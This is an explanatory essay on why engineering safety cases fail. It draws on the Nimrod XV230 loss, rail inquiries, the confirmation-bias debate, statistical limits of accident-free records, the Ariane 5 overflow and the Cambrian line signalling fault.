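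None of Kelly's seven traps covers leaving out the people who operate the system, perhaps because he was writing for the specialists who build safety cases. The Nimrod suggests that this was a serious gap. The aircraft's safety case stated that crews used the cross-feed duct only to start engines, but the Military Aviation Authority confirms that the duct was routinely hot in flight. Someone who flew in the aircraft could have corrected the mistake quickly. Crews had little chance of correcting it later either, because only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to the safety case.

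Neither list includes a count of the safety cases with each fault, so the lists can't show how common paper safety was. But both men had seen many safety cases or heard evidence about them, and the Nimrod safety case is a documented example of nearly every fault they named.

### The railways had the same complaint

Lord Cullen heard much of this several years before the Nimrod was lost. He had recommended safety cases for the offshore industry after Piper Alpha, and he later led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision in west London, which killed 31 people. By then railway companies were writing safety cases too, and several witnesses were unhappy with them.

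Major Holden, a safety consultant and former railway inspector, told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He said that some auditors lacked the necessary skill, and that some may have believed their only job was to compare the railway with its accepted safety case. An auditor who believes this can work carefully and still never ask whether the safety case itself is any good, which Holden called the vital question. Kelly had this weakness in mind when he wrote that a safety case regime needs people who can challenge a case as well as people who can write one.

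Another witness, Brown, an assistant chief inspector of railways, said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". He also linked management's failure to get its message through to all levels with a failure to write documents that people found accessible and helpful. A report Cullen commissioned from the consultancy Entec suggested that employees would be more committed to a safety case if they had helped produce it. Some senior executives told the inquiry they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

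Cullen noted "an existing tendency for safety cases to become bureaucratic", and he didn't want to encourage it. He thought a safety case didn't need to contain the details of every risk assessment, as long as it identified the methods and included references to the rest.

These were the opinions of experienced people, and Haddon-Cave had read them before he compiled his own list, so the two inquiries aren't fully independent evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide is more independent, because it includes problems that its own inspectors have found. These include summaries made too long by cutting and pasting, and safety cases written like technical dissertations, with too little attention to the people who need them.

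This complaint has continued since the Nimrod Review. The Military Aviation Authority, created after it, found that safety cases for military aircraft were "all too often" just stores of evidence, with no argument to connect it. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) treats the "paperwork exercise" as one of three main weaknesses of current practice. He believes that ineffective safety cases greatly outnumber good ones, although he gives no figures.

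### How long should a safety case be?

Some safety cases have to be long. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid explained in *Safety Case Development* that safety cases were growing in size and cost because systems were becoming more complex and certification standards more demanding. The operator of a nuclear reactor needs cooling system calculations and material test results, among many other records, and an engineer may have to consult any of them decades later. Removing these records would shorten the safety case but leave its claims without evidence.

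A short safety case can also be bad. The one for the petrol tank needed one more sentence to state the pumping rate it assumed.

A long safety case is most useful when each reader can find the part they need. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects most operators to arrange their documents in tiers. The top document describes the plant, its main hazards and how the operator controls them, and concludes whether the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. A director should be able to understand it without reading anything else. More detailed justifications come below it, and the experimental results and reliability data are at the bottom. Inspectors also want to be able to trace every operating limit and maintenance task in the safety case to what people do at the plant. By this standard, a page that records a tank's maximum pumping rate and the reason for it is useful, but the pump manufacturer's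 whole specification doesn't belong in the summary.

Hawkins would also separate two kinds of argument that writers usually mix. A *risk argument* explains how the design controls each hazard, and everything in it must bear directly on how that hazard could arise. A *confidence argument* gives reasons to trust a particular part of the risk argument. His example is an insulin infusion pump, whose hazards are low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. A claim about how the pump prevents an overdose would belong in the risk argument. A claim that the engineers tested the pump with reliable equipment would go in a linked confidence argument, where it wouldn't distract a reader who wanted to know how the pump might harm a patient. This seems sensible, but Hawkins demonstrates it only on a simplified pump, and much of the difficulty with a reactor is its size.

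Even a well-organised long safety case has dangers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has seen writers make an unsupported assumption early on and then treat it as a fact in later sections. For example, they might assume that two safety systems are far enough apart that one fire wouldn't destroy both. The regulator also warns about large cases in which different people review and approve the documents one at a time, and everyone then assumes that the whole is sound. At the petrol tank, one engineer could correctly approve the alarm calculation and another the bigger pumps, but the tank would still overflow unless somebody read the two files together.

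## Why do people arguing that a system is safe overlook evidence that it is not?

Deadlines and checklists explain much of paper safety, but an honest engineer with plenty of time can also write a misleading safety case. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret evidence as supporting it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this bias as an objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and engineers still argue about whether she was right.

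### A task with the answer built in

An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is, and can nearly always find some. Leveson wrote in her slides *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is.

Engineers can overlook evidence of danger without hiding anything, because they check bad results more carefully than good ones. Suppose a valve fails a test. The engineer checks the test rig, finds a loose sensor and runs the test again. When a valve passes, nobody checks the rig. Each decision is sensible, but the engineer corrects errors that make the valve look dangerous and misses those that make it look safe.

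A reviewer reads the claims in a safety case in the order its author chose and checks whether the evidence supports each one. In a 2014 discussion among engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the safety researcher Rae summarised Leveson as arguing that the regulator slips into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when it should act as their adversary. At the Nimrod handover, the reviewers already shared the writers' belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

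Leveson concluded that regulators shouldn't certify a system based on an argument that it is safe. She also claims in her slides that the Nimrod inquiry blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases, which overstates its findings. Haddon-Cave blamed particular organisations for preparing the Nimrod safety case badly, and he thought a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft.

### What ten passed tests are worth

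Selecting evidence can do more damage than people expect. Suppose a safe system passes a certain test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.70. Engineers run ten independent tests and report all of them, and the system passes every time. A safe system would do this with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and an unsafe one with probability 0.70¹⁰, or about 0.028. The ten passes therefore favour safety by about 21 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 95 per cent confident that the system is safe.

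Now suppose the author keeps testing until there are ten passes to report, and leaves out the failures. An unsafe system will also produce ten passes, after about 14 tests on average. The author would have written the same report whether or not the system was safe, so the report is not evidence of safety, and the reader should still put the chance that the system is safe at 50 per cent.

Each missing failure would have offset the evidence from nearly six passes, because an unsafe system is six times as likely to fail a test as a safe one.

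| What the reader knows | Odds of safe to unsafe | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tests, ten passes, nothing left out | 21 to 1 | 95% |
| Ten passes, with a 1 in 5 chance that the author would have found ten whatever happened | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Ten passes from an author who would always have found ten | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The same ten passes, plus four failures that the author left out | 1 to 61 | Under 2% |

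The second row is probably the most realistic, since a reader seldom knows how the author chose the evidence. Even a modest suspicion of selection removes most of the value of the ten passes. With the same 1 in 5 suspicion, no number of reported passes could push the odds above 5 to 1.

*Probative Blindness*, a paper on safety activities, describes work that raises people's confidence more than it adds to their knowledge of real problems. The engineers in the third row did this kind of work. They ran real tests that reassured the reader, but nobody outside the team learned anything about the system.

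### Do other kinds of certification avoid the bias?

If a standard required exactly ten tests and a report of every result, the ten passes would be worth 21 to 1 again. Leveson made roughly this argument in the 2014 discussion. She wrote that a developer who has to follow a specific process doesn't choose what to tell the regulator and can't leave out negative evidence. She therefore thought such a process was "not subject to confirmation bias".

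Leveson was answering Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway. Chambers had argued that in any system of regulation, developers make claims and hand over evidence, and they can select facts. He had also pointed out that the record of a review often doesn't show whether the review was any good. Wilkinson, the offshore safety official, made a similar point in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argued that prescriptive rules amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is just as hard to prove as the claim in a safety case. He accepted that confirmation bias mattered, and thought the answer was a regulator that challenges each case rigorously. He was defending his own work, since he had helped build the British and Australian offshore regimes.

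Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld who taught logical reasoning for decades, doubted that the problem had anything to do with safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), he pointed out that assessors of safety cases and assessors of airliners both read documents full of arguments and evidence, and that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. He saw no reason why the assessors' psychology should differ. He also reported no systematic bias among the assessors he worked with, but there were at most about a dozen, and it is hard to notice bias in colleagues one respects.

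Ladkin also thought people were using the term loosely. He reserved it for someone who believes something, acts on it, experiences the world as if it were true, and believes it more for that reason alone. Leveson replied that psychologists don't define it this way. Ladkin did accept that people might approve a long safety case because honest people had worked hard on it. He called that a bias too but wanted another name for it, so the disagreement over the word matters less than it seems.

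Tom Ferrell, who worked in aviation certification, suggested that airliner assessors might do better because several specialists look at most of the data, and at least one of them is supposed to be free of cost and schedule pressure. He said this protection fails when there is political pressure or when reviewers check the format instead of the technical content, and he expected the same to be true of safety cases. If he is right, the reviewers' independence matters more than the kind of document they read.

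Writing a safety case can also change its author's mind. Tracy White, another engineer in the discussion, set out to argue that an emergency door release made a passenger train safer. It was natural to believe this because an accident inquiry had recommended fitting the device. But the evidence showed that the release increased the overall risk, so White couldn't make the claim. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners. Some worried that manufacturers could leave things out of a safety case, but one safety analyst said that writing an argument down made him notice assumptions and ask whether he had evidence for them. These examples show that people can overcome the bias, but not how often they do.

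Leveson and Ladkin were partly answering different questions. She was mainly concerned with which evidence reaches the reviewer, and he with how the reviewer interprets it. A prescribed process could stop people from choosing which evidence to submit, but reviewers could still be too trusting. It also covers only the tests that somebody thought to prescribe, so a rule about alarms would not have applied to the petrol tank's faster pumps.

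An experiment could test which view is right. Researchers could give several teams the same time and information to study a system with 20 known faults. Some teams would write a case that the system is safe, others would carry out a prescribed hazard analysis, and separate reviewers would then examine the results. If Leveson is right, the teams writing safety cases should report fewer of the faults, and their reviewers should catch fewer of the ones the teams missed. If Ladkin is right, there should be little difference. A cheaper study would compare the problems that each set of assessors found in equipment that companies have already put through both kinds of assessment.

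Leveson called for a scientific comparison and thought advocates of safety cases should make it. Some advocates take her criticism seriously. In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, rejected several common objections but called the risk of confirmation bias credible.

### Mistakes in published arguments

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in real safety cases. They found eight that were publicly available and chose three that a reader could follow without specialist knowledge. Two of the researchers independently read all three, marked every step they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

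| Safety case | Length reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Fallacies in the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was evidence that had little to do with the claim. For instance, the authors claimed to have enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid, but only one of their four supporting statements was relevant. In the other three, they just stated that somebody had specified various parts of the training. In the whole-airspace case, the authors argued that the airspace was safe because each region was safe, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to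 the next region.

Greenwell and colleagues concluded that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments. This seems plausible, but three cases are a small sample, and the two about airspace were preliminary. The counts are also rough. The two reviewers agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies in the first case, partly because one of them stopped marking a repeated mistake. Each found two examples of misleading language there, but none matched. A regulator who relies on one careful reader will probably miss many fallacies.

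The study doesn't show whether confirmation bias caused these mistakes, because it didn't compare safety cases with other kinds of certification document. The researchers left fallacies that concern refuting an opponent's argument out of their final list of 33 types, because refutations "seldom appear in safety cases". Their rarity fits Leveson's account, since safety cases would contain many refutations if the people writing them had looked hard for reasons to think their systems unsafe.

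Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, suspected that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) might be partly to blame. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) describes his experiment on whether the choice of notation changes the structure of the argument. He later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. The idea is reasonable, because people using GSN start from the claim that the system is safe and then look for support, but one experiment is weak evidence for it.

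### Can a number measure confidence?

Some researchers have tried to make reviewers rely less on their impressions by calculating how confident they should be. The analyst rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a confidence figure for the top claim.

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve of these techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They tried to reproduce each technique's own worked example, then changed it slightly to see whether the technique could produce an implausible answer. Nine of the twelve did. The other three couldn't be tested fairly, because two had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and the third's example wasn't suited to the test.

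The formula often hid missing or contrary evidence. Suppose a technique averages the confidence that each of a system's 21 hazards is controlled. If the confidence is 95 per cent for 20 hazards and zero for the other, the average is 90 per cent. A manager could easily approve a system with that score, although the remaining hazard might be a fuel fire that nobody can put out. The results also depended on how broadly the analyst defined each hazard. If the analyst splits one of the well-controlled hazards into ten, the average rises to 92 per cent without any change to the system.

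Supporters had little evidence that these techniques work. One group tested its technique on 31 master's students, whose judgements differed from the calculated ones by roughly one step on a five-point scale, but it had used the same students' answers to set up the technique. Another group surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its approach would lead to more accurate assessments, but their agreement doesn't show that it would.

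Graydon and Holloway acknowledged that a technique that sometimes fails badly could still be better than unaided judgement on average, but its supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to prove this. Until they do, a precise figure may do harm by leading people to mistake a guess for a measurement.

### Arguing that the system is unsafe

A more direct remedy is to ask why a system might be unsafe. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes how BlackBerry QNX did this for its operating system. The company prepared six safety cases for the product between 2010 and 2016, each with a GSN diagram and a network of linked probabilities, and all six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the engineers instead recorded every reason they could think of why the system might be unsafe, then tried to eliminate each one.

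The engineers found more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. In previous years, someone had asked whether programmers always published the results of an automatic code check when they submitted a change for review. The programmers said yes, and a sample of records matched their answer. This time, someone asked whether they could think of a time when this hadn't happened. Some said that programmers didn't always publish new results after a reviewer sent the code back for changes. This had worried them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report. The engineers also found that the company sometimes sent customers its list of safety-related bugs late, and that one kind of testing didn't fully represent the random errors that occur in real use.

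This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the engineers applied the method to a real product that had already passed several audits. But it is one company's account of its own work, without a comparison group, and engineers who look at a familiar product in a new way might find more problems whatever the method. Some of the 20 problems were trivial, but not all of them, since the company had to ask its certification body for 13 temporary concessions while it worked on the ones that took longer to fix. The linked probabilities in the earlier safety cases hadn't revealed any of the 20.

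Leveson's own method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is also a direct search for danger. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, including people and software, and then search for ways that control could lead to an accident. Her slides describe an analysis of how an American missile defence system could launch by accident. The analysts found so many ways that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of them every component worked as intended, so a search for broken parts would have missed them. Leveson was promoting the method, but the six-month delay at least suggests that the people running the programme took the findings seriously.

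Other researchers want to keep the safety case but include the arguments against it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching systematically for defeaters and recording each one with the team's response, much as a hazard log records hazards. The paper also proposes a *countercase*, an argument that the top claim is false. Outside reviewers can also challenge the safety case, but they usually get involved late and only occasionally.

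Someone writing a countercase for the petrol tank would argue that the tank will overflow during a delivery. For that to happen, more than 100 cubic metres would have to arrive in the six minutes between the alarm and the closing of the valve, which requires a pumping rate above 1,000 cubic metres an hour. The writer would therefore check how fast the pumps are, which the original argument gave nobody a reason to do.

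Hawkins proposes that people writing a safety case challenge its argument as they write it. After adding each layer of claims, they stop and look for evidence that a claim is false, or for reasons why the evidence might not support it. For instance, a claim that a certain failure can't happen is doubtful if that failure has happened before. This should take less effort than finding the flaw at the end, but so far he has illustrated the method only on a simplified insulin pump.

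A search for defeaters, like a safety case, can be done badly. An author who wants the system approved may list weak objections and rebut them all. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search can suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording which claims a doubt affects and where the doubt came from. Recording the source is useful because a leak reported by a maintenance crew deserves more weight than a possibility somebody suggested in a meeting.

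It is also unclear how much confidence a team should gain from answering all its defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't address doubts that nobody raised. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that engineers have used defeaters on several real systems, and that researchers disagree about what a resolved defeater adds to confidence. Answering 50 doubts probably strengthens a safety case, but how much depends on how hard the team looked for more.

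## When does a good safety record stop being evidence?

An accident-free record is some evidence that a system is safe, but how much depends on how long the record is and whether the system has since changed. Engineers who raise doubts about an old system often hear that it has run for decades without an accident. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" rested on this argument.

### What a clean record can show

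Suppose a fleet of aircraft has flown *n* hours without a certain failure, and the chance of that failure is *p* in every hour, independent of all the other hours. The chance of no failures in *n* hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a clean record would be very unlikely, so statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is given by

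(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

After 400,000 hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 400,000, or 7.5 in a million per hour. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. European rules for large civil aircraft require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which engineers normally take to mean about one in a billion per flying hour. The limit from 400,000 hours is 7,500 times that, and it would take three billion hours without a failure to show from the record alone that the target is met.

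Suppose a design flaw destroys one aircraft per million flying hours, which is 1,000 times worse than the civil target. A fleet with this flaw would still have a 67 per cent chance of flying 400,000 hours without losing an aircraft to it.

The Military Aviation Authority mentions three earlier Nimrod losses, so the record wasn't clean. One aircraft hit several birds and another stalled too close to the ground. The crew of the third, XW666, ditched it after electrical and mechanical failures led to a punctured fuel tank and a fire they couldn't put out. Counting that fire as one failure in n flights raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Someone could argue that the fire shouldn't count because it had a different cause, but people who cited 30 years of successful flying should at least have had to make that argument.

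### Four assumptions

The rule of three applies to future hours of operation only if the system's design, use and condition are the same as they were in the past hours, and if people reported the failures that occurred. The Nimrod met none of these four conditions.

The Nimrod's early flying hours were no evidence about the safety of its later design, which combined a hot duct, a conditioning pack and refuelling equipment. Derivative aircraft such as the Boeing 737 MAX raise the same problem. For the risk of a fuel overflow, even the later flying hours are the wrong thing to count, because that danger arises only during air-to-air refuelling. If, hypothetically, the fleet had refuelled in the air 1,000 times without a fire, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of fire would be about 3 in 1,000 per refuelling, however many hours the fleet had flown.

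The RAF bought XV230 to patrol the sea but later used it for surveillance over land, a role that FlightGlobal noted it was never intended for. In this role, according to SPE, fuel arrived faster and at higher pressure when the aircraft refuelled in the air than it did on the ground, and closing valves sent surges through the pipes. Later modelling suggested that these surges may have exceeded the couplings' design limit of 110 pounds per square inch, but nobody did that analysis until after the accident. In the heat of Iraq and Afghanistan, the seals may also have reached more than 70°C, a temperature at which the rubber-like material starts to seal less tightly.

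A good safety record can stop being evidence when the condition of the aircraft changes. SPE gives the rate of fuel leaks as 0.5 per 1,000 flying hours in 1980 and 3.5 in 2000. If the rate rose steadily, the average over those twenty years was 2, so an engineer who used the average would have underestimated the rate in 2000 by nearly half. Some of the new seals the RAF bought from 2000 were also defective, because they swelled in aircraft fuel. Someone discovered the defect in 2005, but the purchasing specification was still wrong when XV230 was lost. The RAF had hoped to replace the aircraft six years before the loss.

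If only a fraction *r* of failures gets reported, the upper limit becomes 3/(r × n), so when people report one failure in ten, the limit is ten times higher. In May 2007 the Ministry of Defence confirmed 25 Nimrod fuel leaks in six months, according to BBC News' *MoD confirms aircraft fuel leaks* (2007). The minister's answer to Parliament, which Tappers Dad (2007) copied into the forum thread *Nimrod Information*, defined a leak as any leakage from couplings, pipes or tanks. But *Nimrod fuel leaks exceed 300 mark* (2008), by Irwin Mitchell, the law firm that represented the families, reports that crews did not have to record every leak until November 2006, and that more than 300 followed. That is at least 11 a month, against about four a month in the minister's answer. It seems more likely that the earlier count was incomplete than that leaks became more frequent.

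People can also report a problem and then forget it. FlightGlobal reported that flight tests of the Nimrod AEW3, a radar version of the aircraft, had identified the fire risk in the mid-1980s, but that nobody took corrective action on the MR2 fleet, to which XV230 belonged. Experience in service had also shown, according to the Military Aviation Authority, that fuel from the overflow valve could run back along the fuselage and get in again through joints and seals, but the safety case left this out.

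### Once in a million hours

The safety case put the rate of fuel coupling leaks at one per million flying hours. That figure was wrong, but the size of the error depends on whether it was the rate for each coupling or for the whole aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority's account doesn't specify. SPE counts more than 400 couplings on a Nimrod, so the difference is large.

The leak counts give an estimate of how many hours the fleet flew each year. One coupling leak a fortnight is 26 a year, and 25 leaks of all kinds in six months is 50 a year. At 3.5 leaks per 1,000 hours, the fleet would have flown between 7,000 and 14,000 hours a year. The estimate is rough because it combines a rate from 2000 with counts from 2006 and 2007, but 10,000 hours is a reasonable round number.

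| Meaning of "once in a million flying hours" | Leaks it predicts in 10,000 hours | Leaks at the rate in 2000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak from any coupling on the aircraft | 0.01, or one a century | 35 | 3,500 times |
| A leak from one particular coupling | 4 | 35 | About 9 times |

SPE's rate covers the whole fuel system, so both gaps may be somewhat too large. With the Military Aviation Authority's figure of 26 coupling leaks a year, the gaps would be factors of 2,600 and 6.5.

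The safety case's estimate of one leak per million hours probably applies to each coupling. With 400 couplings, the aircraft would have 0.4 leaks per 1,000 hours, which is close to the actual rate of 0.5 in 1980. The match may be a coincidence, but the safety case did claim to take its estimate "from in-service data", so the figure may have been about right a quarter of a century earlier.

The mistake mattered even on this kinder reading. According to SPE, the compartment where the fire started had nine couplings. At one leak per coupling per million hours, the fleet would have had a leak there about once every 11 years. At the rate in 2000, it would have had one about every 15 months, assuming all couplings were equally likely to leak.

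### Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European Space Agency (ESA) launched the first Ariane 5, the successor to its Ariane 4 rocket. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket veered off its path at 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board's report (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. Part of it aligned the system before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

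ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket behaved normally until 36 seconds into the flight. During alignment, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too big. The unit treated the error as a hardware fault and shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

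The Ariane 4 engineers found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the velocity figure on Ariane 4's trajectory. The Ariane 5 partners then agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked the old reasoning against it. Lions concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 movements would have exposed the fault.

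A longer record on Ariane 4 would not have revealed this fault, because the failure could not occur on Ariane 4's trajectory, although it was certain on Ariane 5's. The rule of three does not apply in such a case, since it assumes that each hour is an independent chance for the failure to occur. The backup was useless because a second unit protects against random breakdowns, and both units had the same design fault. Lions criticised the view that software should be considered correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended the opposite assumption.

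### "Proven in use"

Some standards let a manufacturer rely on past use instead of repeating the original analysis. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows this for software under Route 2S. The supplier must document that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely and that the new operating environment is "sufficiently close" to the old one. Ladkin, who was working on clearer guidance, thought these requirements were weak because few people knew how close the environments had to be or which documents were enough. When suppliers found out which documents they needed, he wrote, they protested that "Nobody has that kind of material!" Assessors then came under pressure to accept less.

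The rule of three shows why suppliers protest. For a system in continuous operation, the standard's lowest safety level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which takes 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate with 95 per cent confidence. The highest level allows fewer than one in 100 million hours, which takes 300 million failure-free hours to demonstrate with the same confidence.

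Suppliers can easily overstate how many hours their products have run. A company with 1,000 units in service for a year might claim 8.76 million operating hours. If customers switched each unit on for an hour a day, the real figure is 365,000.

A sound argument therefore needs hours of actual operation with the same version of the software, and some reason to think that customers would have noticed and reported failures. It also needs a comparison of the software's inputs in its old and new uses. For Ariane 5, comparing the rocket's horizontal velocity with Ariane 4's would have been enough to raise the alarm.

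### Which old claims to reopen

A long safety record is still good evidence when whatever kept the system safe in the past remains in place. In the 2014 discussion of confirmation bias, another engineer brought up the turkeys that trust the farmer until he kills them. Ladkin replied that when turkeys live to a great age because the farmer likes them, their trust was a "successful empirical induction".

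Investigators at the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, used a record this way after finding degraded seals in an engine fuel component on a Fokker airliner. They noted that leaks from the component and others in the same area had caused no engine fires on Fokker 70 and 100 aircraft in over 26 million flying hours. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.2 such fires per ten million flying hours. This record is much longer than the Nimrod's, and it concerns the event that worried the investigators. It is weaker evidence of how likely a leak is to cause a fire, because that estimate depends on the number of leaks observed. If there had been 30 leaks without a fire, the upper limit would still be about 10 per cent per leak.

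Redoing every old analysis would also take too much work. A large system's safety case can rely on thousands of inherited claims, most of them true, and engineers who recheck them all have less time for the dangerous ones.

An engineer can first ask what would happen if a safety claim were false. If nobody could be seriously hurt, the claim doesn't need to be reopened. Otherwise, it can stand if the design, use and condition haven't changed since someone last justified it, failures would have been reported, and the record is long enough to support the claimed failure rate. Claims that don't meet these conditions get a quick check, and only those that fail it need a new analysis.

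| Inherited claim | What had changed | Cheap check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Nimrod fuel coupling leaks once in a million hours | Age of seals, heat, refuelling pressure | Count a year's leaks | False |
| The Nimrod's duct is in use only during engine starts | Conditioning pack added | Ask a crew | False |
| Ariane's velocity figure fits in 16 bits | Trajectory | Feed the new trajectory to the real unit | False |
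| Leaks in this part of a Fokker engine don't cause fires | Condition of seals | Count fires in 26 million hours | Holds to about one in 9 million hours |

The right checks are easy to choose after an accident, and an engineer using this test beforehand would also reopen many claims that turn out to be true. But the checks on the Nimrod would have taken days, while its safety case took four years.

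A natural time to apply the test is when deciding whether to keep an aircraft in service beyond its planned retirement. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASIM Issue 4*, its manual on keeping aircraft sound as they age, covers both these extensions and audits of ageing aircraft. The audits at first covered only structure, according to the Ageing Aircraft Programmes Working Group's *A Framework for Ageing Aircraft Audits*, so they would not have included a worn fuel seal. The losses of XV230 and two airliners prompted a rethink of that scope.

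The test works only on claims that someone has made, and the Nimrod safety case contained no claim about fuel running back from the overflow valve. Inspecting the aircraft might have helped. Musketeer Solutions' *SAAG Paper 005* reports that surveys of Nimrods, Hercules and other aircraft greatly improved the Ministry's understanding of how they were ageing. An engineer standing beside a Nimrod could have seen that the valve was just forward of a compartment containing a hot duct.

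## Who should write a safety case, and can a paid assessor check it?

Suppose the petrol tank from the first section still needs a safety case, and three parties offer to write it. The firm that built the tank knows why the alarm sounds at 900 cubic metres, but nobody has told it about the bigger pumps. The pipeline company's staff know how fast the petrol arrives, but they may have no engineer who can work out how that affects the alarm. The third party is a consultant who has written fifty safety cases but has never seen the tank.

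All three would prefer to find the tank safe. If they found a fault, the builder might have to repair it at its own expense, the pipeline company might have to stop deliveries, and the consultant might not get another contract. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. Some of the consultants who wrote them had little practical knowledge of the equipment, might never have visited it, and called their own paperwork "bumpf".

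Sir Clive Loader, who ran the RAF's Air Command, said after the loss of XV230 that air and ground crews know most about how their aircraft are flown and have the greatest personal stake in safety. But crews don't commission safety cases, and few could do engineering calculations such as working out the pressure in a fuel coupling.

### The intelligent customer

An organisation that can't write the whole safety case has to buy some of it. An *intelligent customer* knows enough to specify the work it pays for, question it, and refuse it if it is bad. The buyer of the tank's safety case should be able to ask at what pumping rate the argument stops being true, but it doesn't need to be able to design an alarm.

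The Nimrod project team did not act as an intelligent customer at any stage, according to the summary reproduced by Parallel Project Training. Haddon-Cave described the team's monitoring of BAE Systems as the "antonym of intelligent", as quoted by Human Factors 101.

A buyer that tries to be intelligent can still fail. Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway lines, had little experience of in-cab signalling when it bought a pilot system for the Cambrian lines in Wales. It hired contract staff who had installed such systems elsewhere, set up review groups with outside experts, and had an independent safety assessor. None of them noticed a dangerous flaw, which stayed in the system for more than six years.

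### The speed limits that vanished

On the morning of 20 October 2017, a train on the Cambrian Coast line ran at about 80 km/h through a temporary 30 km/h limit, set to give people at a level crossing enough time to see trains coming. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported that his display was wrong. In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) traced the fault.

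The computer that sent speed limits to trains lost the temporary ones whenever it restarted, so a second system, called GEST, uploaded them again. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, had designed GEST to a lower safety standard than this job required, so it relied on signallers to check on a screen that the limits had arrived. But the same piece of GEST's software uploaded the limits and supplied the information on the screen. When that software stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, the limits didn't arrive, but the screen still showed them as loaded.

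The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. GEST was based on a version for a French high-speed line, and the assessor had seen no evidence that anyone had independently assessed that version. It raised this as an observation in its most serious category. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no safety case of its own because the French railway, SNCF, hadn't required one. Ansaldo also sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French system, which listed five issues relevant to GEST, all since closed. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed its observation.

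But the French system was unfinished. Ansaldo later changed it so that the main computer kept its temporary limits through a restart, which happened to remove the danger in France. The Welsh system stayed as it was, and the assessor didn't know about the change.

The assessor's check had the same weakness as the signallers' check, because each relied on information that came through the thing being checked. RAIB thought it only "possible" that Network Rail's review panel would have asked for more assurance about GEST if the observation had stayed open.

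### How Britain organises independent assessment

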